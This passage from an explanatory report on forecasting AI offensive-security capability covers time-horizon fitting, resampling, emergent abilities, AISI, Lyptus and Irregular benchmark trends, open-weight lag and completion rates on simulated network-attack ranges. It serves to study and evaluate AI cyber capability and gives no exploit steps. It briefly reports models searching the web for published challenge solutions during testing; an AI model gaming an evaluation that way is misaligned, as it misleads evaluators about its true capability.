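| 3rd | 19% | 17.5% |
| 4th | 33% | 26% |
| 5th | 51% | 32% |
| 6th | 69% | 36% |
| 7th | 82% | 38% |

Both curves fit the two measurements exactly. They differ by only 1.5 percentage points for the third model, but by the seventh, one forecast is more than twice the other. Even if the first two shares were known perfectly, telling 19% from 17.5% for the third model with reasonable confidence would take more than 2,500 independent test items, and security tests usually have far fewer.

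More data from the early part of the curve does little to help predict a plateau. Kwa and colleagues considered fitting their time horizons with a curve that levels off, but decided against it because the early part of such a curve looks almost the same as exponential growth. Their data showed no sign of levelling off, so they concluded that there was essentially no way to predict whether or when a plateau would come.

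A more useful estimate of the ceiling on AI's share comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't depend on the curve. If no model has solved a group of items, evaluators can ask experts to attempt them and check whether the scoring works. They can also list the steps that AI could not take for legal or contractual reasons, however capable it became.

Even a ceiling just below 100% matters to anyone who needs high reliability. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a perfect model would score 98%. METR points out that the method would then estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero.

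### How forecasters estimate uncertainty

**Resampling tasks and attempts.** Resampling, also called bootstrapping, shows how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. Software draws tasks from the test at random, putting each one back, until it has as many as the original test, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It then does the same with the attempts at each task and refits the curve. AISI repeats this 1,000 times and Kwa and colleagues 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

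Kwa and colleagues sample whole families of similar tasks first, because ten versions of one puzzle provide less information than ten different puzzles. Repeated attempts at one task also provide overlapping information. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%.

The intervals can be very wide. METR's original test gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger version of the test, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The larger test reduced the top of the interval from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

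The slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. A resample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so it mostly moves the whole line up without making it much steeper.

Resampling can't reveal problems that affect the whole test, such as errors in the human completion times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

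To measure this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated that relationship back to zero error. The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it is very uncertain because it extends the relationship beyond the data.

Resampling also doesn't show whether developers have trained their models on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks were in the 1 to 4 hour range, where the best models' horizons lay in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even by accident, by training on a few subjects.

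When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks. It attributes the drop to the large effect a handful of tasks can have on a result, since several of the public tasks involve a kind of optimisation problem that Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

A forecaster can check whether a single model is driving the trend by removing each model in turn and refitting the line. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, the straight line fitted to log-odds against date predicted a share of 44% for January 2027. The prediction becomes 82% without A, 51% without B and 28% without C, so a forecast based on so few models can change a lot when one is removed.

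AISI's security trend held up much better, since dropping any one model changed the estimated doubling time by well under a month. But a check like this can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet, and the next two models AISI reported on both beat the trend by a wide margin. It also misses anything all the models share, such as a low token budget.

A surprise like that does not necessarily mean that progress has accelerated, so it is not enough reason to extrapolate from the newest models alone. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test a method for detecting such accelerations. The method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also gave false positives in 38% of the cases where there was no acceleration.

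Forecasters can try several curve shapes, because the logistic curve and its alternatives look similar in the middle but differ at the ends. The Cauchy curve, for example, approaches 0% and 100% more slowly than the logistic. If we match the two curves at 50%, the Cauchy curve gives 27% where the logistic gives 25%, but 9% where the logistic gives 1%.

METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally varied less, because their horizons were further from the lengths where the test runs out of tasks.

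In one experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. When the real model occasionally fails one, the best fit is a shallower curve, which extends further into the long tasks. Removing those failures makes the fitted curve steeper. METR also tried capping the chance of success at 99.5% on even the easiest tasks, so that a rare failure wouldn't distort the rest of the curve.

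The shape of the trend over time matters much more for a long-range forecast. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four trends to METR's results: a straight line, two that curve upwards and one that levels off. The straight line represents exponential growth in the time horizon. All four fit the past results about equally well. The trend that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three always did eventually, though on different dates.

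A METR researcher objected that the alternatives would not fit results going back to 2019. Moss refitted them with the older data and found that the curves still fitted almost equally well, although none of the smooth curves fitted a visible bend in the trend well. Kwa and colleagues defend the exponential for its simplicity. It fitted their data very closely with only two adjustable numbers, and with just 12 leading models, a more flexible curve would probably fit the noise. That is a good reason to make the exponential the central forecast, but it doesn't make the other curves improbable. A forecaster who publishes only the exponential's confidence interval leaves out most of the disagreement about the distant future.

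A **backtest** fits the method to results from before some past date, then compares its predictions with what happened afterwards. It is the only one of these checks that tests predictions of later results. For the test to be fair, the forecaster must also use only the task difficulties and capability scores that could have been calculated at the time, since later models' results affect both.

A backtest's result can depend on its cut-off date. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose September 2024, just before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their method slightly underestimated the following year's progress. A cut-off in a period of steadier progress would have been an easier test. Even a good series of backtests covers only a few years of AI development, and its forecasts are not independent, because one change in training methods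 can make them all less accurate.

Kwa and colleagues combined several of these checks to estimate when AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks. Their 80% confidence interval was about two years wide. They said this interval left out most of their real uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the results would carry over to real work.

### Do abilities appear abruptly?

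All these methods assume that weaker models' results are evidence about how stronger models will perform. In 2022, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On several tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

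In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring often created the jump. Under the usual rule, a sum with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as a completely wrong answer. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement with size became gradual. Using more test questions, they also found that small models already did slightly better than chance.

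Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady progress on long answers, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because they also saw them on tasks where the model only had to pick from a few options.

Much security testing is all-or-nothing, because a model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and the odds of success on each step double with every new model.

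| Model | Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 67% | 1.7% |
| 2nd | 80% | 10.7% |
| 3rd | 89% | 31% |
| 4th | 94% | 55% |

Success on each of the attack's ten steps rises smoothly, while success on the whole attack goes from almost nothing to more than half in three generations. Extending the first two whole-attack results as a straight line in log-odds predicts 45% for the third model, but the correct figure is 31%. Forecasters would do better to extrapolate success on each step and then calculate the chance of completing all ten.

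A sudden jump in a score can matter even if, as Schaeffer and colleagues rightly argued, a different score would make the same progress look gradual. For example, an attacker who needs to complete all ten steps of an attack gains little from a model that usually fails at least one of them.

Later results suggest that a share across many tasks is much easier to predict than success on a particular task. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reported in 2024 that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve that they could predict from weaker models. Success on an individual task can still change suddenly. In METR's test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one machine-learning task, and its successor, Opus 4.6, passed every attempt. The task has a graded score, and METR counts a pass only if the model matches the average of people who worked for about eight hours, so the underlying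 score may have risen far less sharply than the pass rate.

Nguyen and Fithian found a high proportion of all-pass and all-fail records, which supports the same conclusion. A model tends to be either able or unable to do a task, and a smooth overall curve can result from many tasks becoming solvable at different times.

Task length is only a rough guide to when AI will be able to do a given task. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, they would be able to do the harder task about 11 months after an average one of the same length. Length may be an even poorer guide in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at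 it, both in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

Predictions are especially difficult while every model is still on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Partial credit can help, because it shows differences between models that all fail outright, but it makes time horizons harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues thought that using graded scores instead of pass or fail overstated recent models' horizons, since averaging half marks is usually easier than matching a human half the time. It probably also made the trend too steep, because longer tasks were more likely to have graded scores.

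## How fast has the length of security tasks that AI completes grown?

Estimates from AISI and Lyptus Research of the doubling time of AI's time horizon on offensive security tasks range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate and 2.3-fold at the slower one. Much of the disagreement is due to which years each estimate covers.

### AISI's narrow suite

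AISI calculates its time horizons from its narrow cyber suite, a set of short tasks that test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The full suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of them: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

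The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Those six tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but AISI has only a few human timings for them.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and 80% success thresholds. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publicised the figure the following month in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time at the 80% threshold had fallen to 4.7 months.

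That revision brings the forecast date for an 8-hour horizon forward by more than a year. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. Growing from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate.

The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. The estimate is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results for the same period.

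Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's trends in April 2026. The suite can't measure how far above, because the two models nearly saturated it.

A perfect score on six ten-hour tasks is compatible with a 50% horizon of either 100 or 1,000 hours, though these are more than three doublings apart. Suppose b, the steepness of the success curve, is 1. A model with a 100-hour horizon would succeed on a ten-hour task 91% of the time, and a model with a 1,000-hour horizon 99% of the time. If each model tried six such tasks once, and the results were independent, the first would solve all six 56% of the time and the second 94% of the time.

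Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a single capability score. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 3 months ahead. If time horizons moved in step with this score, being 7 months ahead at AISI's February rate would mean a horizon about 2.8 times as long as the trend predicted. However, most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, so the score would overstate the overall security lead of a model that is unusually good at building them.

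The jump also showed a weakness of plotting progress by release date. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that did better. A chart that gives each model one date and one result has no obvious way to show that improvement.

In its analysis of the two models, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. By December, however, it had found "no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a new cyber range, which they solved the first time AISI used it.

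GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but this is the model's running time, not a time horizon. The December result therefore supports the view that progress is fast but doesn't give a new doubling time. AISI had earlier decided not to estimate horizons from its ranges because it had only two.

### From a hobby project to Lyptus Research

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks. He paid for the tests himself, which limited how many models he could include and how often he could run them.

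| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short terminal tasks) | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Peters timed some and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash (turning instructions into commands) | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' challenges) | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYUCTF (university competitions) | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
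| Cybench (global competitions) | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | Mostly the first team to solve each challenge |

Peters tested nine models, giving each one attempt at each task and, on the capture-the-flag challenges, at most 15 or 25 tool uses. He fitted the trend to the seven models he classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. He found a doubling time of about 5 months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes.

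Both numbers are rough. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributed this to chance because he had run each task only once and had few tasks longer than ten minutes. He also thought it nearly certain that many of the public challenges were in the models' training data, which would make the horizons too long. During testing, he caught models searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their network access.

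The human times probably made the horizons too short. The Cybench times come from the first team to solve each challenge, an elite team working against the clock, and Peters also used these times as a reference when estimating the other challenges. METR had found a horizon of about an hour for software tasks, ten times as long as Peters's figure. When a reader raised the problem with the human times, Peters agreed that it could explain a significant part of this gap. He also suggested that attacks may be harder for AI than programming, because one wrong step can ruin an attack and the target gives little indication of what went wrong.

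To fix the main problems with the first study, Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned a follow-up with three to five attempts at each task and time estimates from a security professional. They also planned to use tasks based on real software vulnerabilities, because every long task in the first study had been a competition puzzle. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that this work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit.

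Clark (2026) quotes the main results of a 2026 Lyptus study in *Import AI 452*. The study tested 15 models, from GPT-2 to early 2026 releases, on 291 tasks. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates for the tasks. With 2 million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, about the same as GPT-5.3 Codex. Lyptus calculated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The two newest models were above both trend lines.

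Peters's doubling time of 5 months and Lyptus's of 5.7 months cover different periods, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. Peters's trend starts in 2019, and the comparable Lyptus figure is 9.8 months, almost twice as long.

The oldest models help explain this disagreement. Counting back from 6 minutes in June 2025 with a doubling time of 5 months gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, far shorter than any task in Peters's study. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder. When a model fails nearly every task, the fitting method has to give it a horizon shorter than the tasks in the test, and a long trend line depends heavily on how much shorter. Peters also assumed, plausibly but without testing them, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail every capture-the-flag challenge, and he had no models from between March 2022 and June 2024.

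The estimates that start in 2024 are therefore more useful for forecasting the next year or two, even though they cover a shorter period. Among these, AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is fairly close to Lyptus's 5.7 months, although the two groups tested differently.

| | AISI (February 2026) | Peters (2025) | Lyptus (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Narrow suite, up to 12 hours | 552, from 1 second to 25 hours | 291 |
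| Human times | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals |
| Limit per attempt | 2.5 million tokens | 15 or 25 tool calls on capture-the-flag challenges | 2 million tokens |
| Success threshold | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

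A difference of one month still adds up. Over two years, a horizon grows about 34-fold at AISI's rate and about 19-fold at Lyptus's.

### Why 6 minutes and 3 hours don't make a trend

A reader who sees only the headline results, 6 minutes in June 2025 and 3.2 hours in February 2026, could infer a doubling time of 1.6 months, since the second is 32 times the first, or five doublings in eight months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 3.2 hours to about 580 hours by February 2027, compared with 14 hours at Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months.

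Most of the increase from Peters's 6 minutes to Lyptus's 3.2 hours comes from differences between the two studies. At Lyptus's growth rate, a horizon of 3.2 hours implies one of 73 minutes eight months earlier, in June 2025, or somewhat less if we start from the trend line, since the newest models were above it. Peters measured 6 minutes for the models of that time. So better models account for a roughly 2.6-fold increase, and differences between the studies account for the other 12-fold or so.

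Lyptus added tasks based on real vulnerabilities, had professionals calibrate the human times, and replaced the cap on tool calls with a token budget. Peters had also run each task only once, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could move a model's horizon.

If every human time in a study is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. Peters's horizons could therefore be much too low even if his growth rate is right. Changing the token budget can alter both the horizons and the doubling time. In work with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual.

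Researchers have to run some of the old models on the new tasks to extend a trend from one test to another. Lyptus ran GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on its new tasks, so its results form their own trend and don't depend on the 6-minute figure.

### Irregular's success rates by difficulty

A time horizon combines results on easy and hard tasks into one number. Irregular, a company that sells security testing, has instead published success rates for each difficulty level, which directly measure AI's share of items. Its Atomic Tasks are self-contained problems in areas such as network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and avoiding detection.

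Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* covers 18 months up to late 2025. Success rates on easy and medium tasks rose steadily. The success rate on hard tasks, which require expert-level research skills, stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn.

The rise on hard tasks is much faster than expected from the time-horizon trends. If "near zero" means 2%, then with b at 1 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the figure should have risen to about 4% by late autumn. Going from 2% to 60% takes more than six doublings of the odds.

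Some of the difference may come from how Irregular collected the data. Each point is an average over the best models available at the time, and the scaffolds changed between points, so the results don't come from a capability ladder. Irregular credits the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolding together, and a forecaster can't use it to measure the effect of any one of them.

The public benchmark Cybench shows a similar pattern. Most models scored below 25% on it through late 2024, but the top score had reached 82% by November 2025. Developers may have trained their models on Cybench's published challenges, while Irregular keeps its tasks private to prevent this. Because results rose steeply on both, memorised answers probably don't explain the whole rise. But outsiders can't check whether Irregular's private tasks are as hard as it believes, and Irregular sells security testing,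 so it benefits when customers think AI attacks are becoming more dangerous.

In early 2025, results on the hard tasks were still on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Results on the easy and medium tasks were already improving, but they couldn't show when results on the hard tasks would start to improve.

Later results from Irregular suggest that AI performance doesn't improve in parallel on tasks of different difficulty, though the simple formula assumes it does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a newer test in which the model has a goal but no planted vulnerability or set route to that goal.

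| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5-fold |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

If the formula held exactly, the odds would have risen by the same factor at every difficulty level, but they rose more than four times as much on easy tasks as on medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones. That may be chance, but it is hard to explain if the difficulty labels rank the tasks by how hard they are for AI. Both models' Elite results were zero, so they are no more useful for forecasting than the results on hard Atomic Tasks were in early 2025.

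CyScenarioBench requires the model to carry out an operation with several stages and recover from its own mistakes. Average success rose from 27% to 59% between the same two models. The odds of success rose about fourfold, which is within the range for FrontierCyber.

### Forecasting from the open-weight lag

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After releasing one, the developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people removing its safeguards. Security planners therefore want to know how soon open-weight models will match today's best closed models.

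AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performed about as well as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. We can forecast when an open-weight model will match a current closed model by adding this lag to the closed model's release date. If a closed model released today completes 60% of a task and the lag is six months, an open-weight model should complete about 60% six months from now.

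This method assumes only that the lag will stay about the same, so it needs no growth curve, ceiling or doubling time. But its range is short, because it can't forecast a share that no closed model has reached yet.

In July 2026, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each narrow task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

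| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (similar) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (similar) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (similar) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" range | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (better) | More than 7 months |

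The last result lies outside AISI's headline range because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are so few ranges. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus independently found a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2.

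The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the best models are improving faster. If their time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the closed models' horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of open-weight models. If it doubles every 8 months, the same lag means a horizon only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. Open-weight models can therefore fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks.

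Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can be used to test the method. Adding 4 to 7 months to April 2026 predicts that an open-weight model would match them between August and November. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported that open models could soon have similar abilities. But AISI warned that its own figures don't predict whether future open-weight models will repeat the jump those two models made.

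The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out in July. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each vulnerability, the benchmark records how far the model gets towards being able to run any code on the target, which is the most severe outcome.

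Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 didn't reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on 20 on average. If we treat the tasks as independent, zero successes in 41 tasks suggests a true success rate below about 7%. But all 41 vulnerabilities are in one piece of software, so the result may not hold for other targets.

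Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven of ten. Its lag therefore depends on whether we measure a single completion or reliability. If one completion is enough, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the closed models of April, but it was still behind in reliability. These results don't contradict a predicted lag of 4 to 7 months, since Kimi K3 came out only three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

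Evaluators can't yet measure the lag for the most severe outcome on ExploitBench because no open-weight model has caught up there. They know only that the lag is at least as long as the time that has passed so far. An average based only on cases where open-weight models have caught up leaves out the abilities they are slowest to match, so a forecast from it will tend to be too early for those abilities.

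The lag could be shorter in practice because the open models AISI tested cost much less to run than the closed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. AISI gave open and closed models the same number of tokens, but an attacker with a fixed budget could let DeepSeek V4-Pro work for longer or try more often. Where extra attempts help, a comparison at equal cost would show a smaller lag than AISI's.

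## How much of a simulated network attack do successive models complete?

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out dozens of steps in a row without help, while the tasks behind its time horizons test one skill at a time. The ranges are therefore the most direct public measure of the share of an attack's steps that AI completes.

The corporate network in "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. McFadyen and colleagues report that the evaluators tell the model whether it has completed the whole task but not whether it has made partial progress, so the model must judge that for itself.

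### From 16 steps to the whole attack

With 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, or 50%. Claude Mythos Preview came out two months later and averaged 22 steps, or 69%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

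| Model | Release | Attempts with 100 million tokens | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | November 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | April 2026 | 10 | 3 |
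| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | April 2026 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 10 | 3 |

As of March 2026, six models had made 40 attempts in total, and none of the attempts had completed the attack, although newer models were completing more steps than older ones. A forecaster who counted only completions would have missed this progress.

Completion rates based on ten attempts are rough. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The later version's better result on "The Last Ones" could therefore be luck, though the results on the second simulated network make that less likely.

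This range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about how well it could attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI says no model had done before.

Among later models, Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts.

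All these results depend on the token budget. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens, so any comparison that includes them has to use results at 10 million tokens or fewer. That limit understates the newest models' capability the most. On AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used, as The Decoder describes it, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply past 1 million tokens.

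The number of attempts also changes along the chart. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 with up to 100 million. If those five happened to be already ahead of the others at 10 million tokens, the average would rise beyond that point even if the extra tokens achieved nothing.

McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Mythos Preview, had levelled off, gaining less than a third of a step per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. An attempt can't score higher than 32 steps, so the share of steps completed is starting to saturate for the strongest models.

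### Why completions lag behind steps

If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, r, and an attempt ends at the first failure, the chance of completing all 32 steps is r³², and the average number of steps completed is r + r² + … + r³².

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Share of steps | Whole attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 27% | 3% |
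| 95% | 15.3 | 48% | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 73% | 52% |
| 99.5% | 29.5 | 92% | 85% |

A model with a 5% chance of failing at each step will probably fail at least once in a 32-step attack, and one failure is enough to end the attack.

The share of steps is more informative at lower reliability, and the completion rate at higher reliability. When reliability rises from 80% to 90%, the share of steps more than doubles, but the completion rate is still only 3%, so a model would fail all ten of its attempts about 70% of the time. When reliability rises from 95% to 99.5%, the share of steps nearly doubles, but the completion rate more than quadruples.

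This also means the two measures can't both follow a straight line in log-odds. Raising reliability from 80% to 90% adds about 1.0 to the log-odds of the share of steps and 3.8 to the log-odds of completion. Raising it from 95% to 98% adds about 1.1 to the first and 1.5 to the second. If the share of steps grows along a logistic curve, the completion rate rises faster than a logistic curve at first and then slows down. This is why extrapolating from the first two completion rates in the earlier ten-step example gave too high a forecast.

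### Are the steps independent?

AISI's results give a rough test of these assumptions. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a reliability of 95.3% per step and a completion rate of 22%, but it completed none of its ten attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies a reliability of 97.6% per step and a completion rate of 46%, but it completed 3 of 10. Either shortfall alone could easily be chance, but if the assumptions were right for both models, the chance of three or fewer completions in the 20 attempts would be only about 5%.

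The failed attempts also got further than they would have if all steps were equally hard. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten attempts. The three full completions account for 96 of these, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each, compared with an expected 13 to 14. Opus 4.6's failures averaged 16 steps, compared with an expected 12 or so. Both results are consistent with the hardest steps coming fairly late.

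A single hard step could produce Mythos Preview's results. If the model succeeded at the nineteenth step 30% of the time and at every other step always, it would average 22.2 steps and complete 30% of its attempts. The real attempts probably ended at several different steps, but this example fits the published figures better than 32 equally hard steps would.

GLM-5.2 provides more direct evidence. According to AISI, this open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If every step were equally hard, two models that did equally well on the first 11 would probably perform similarly on the rest. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or was losing the ability to sustain a long plan. The second explanation would also violate the independence assumption, because reliability would fall as the attempt went on.

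A model that fails at a step can often try again, and each extra try uses tokens. If a single try works half the time, a model with five tries per step gets through a step 97% of the time and completes 36% of 32-step attacks. With ten tries, it gets through a step 99.9% of the time and completes 97% of attacks. A bigger token budget could therefore greatly raise the completion rate of a model whose failures are mostly due to chance. It wouldn't help a model that can't do one of the steps at all, which may be why Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before it ran out of tokens.

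The same distinction determines how much repeating whole attempts helps. AISI estimates that an attempt with 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 attempts by DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about as much as one by Opus 4.6. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 1% chance of completing the attack each time, 71 attempts would give it a 51% chance of succeeding at least once, but if it always got stuck at the same step, all 71 would fail.

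A forecaster who uses step-level success rates, as in the ten-step example, should therefore estimate each rate separately, using only the attempts that reached that step. The forecast then depends mainly on a few hard steps. If a new model improves only on steps that earlier models always completed, its completion rate won't change.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

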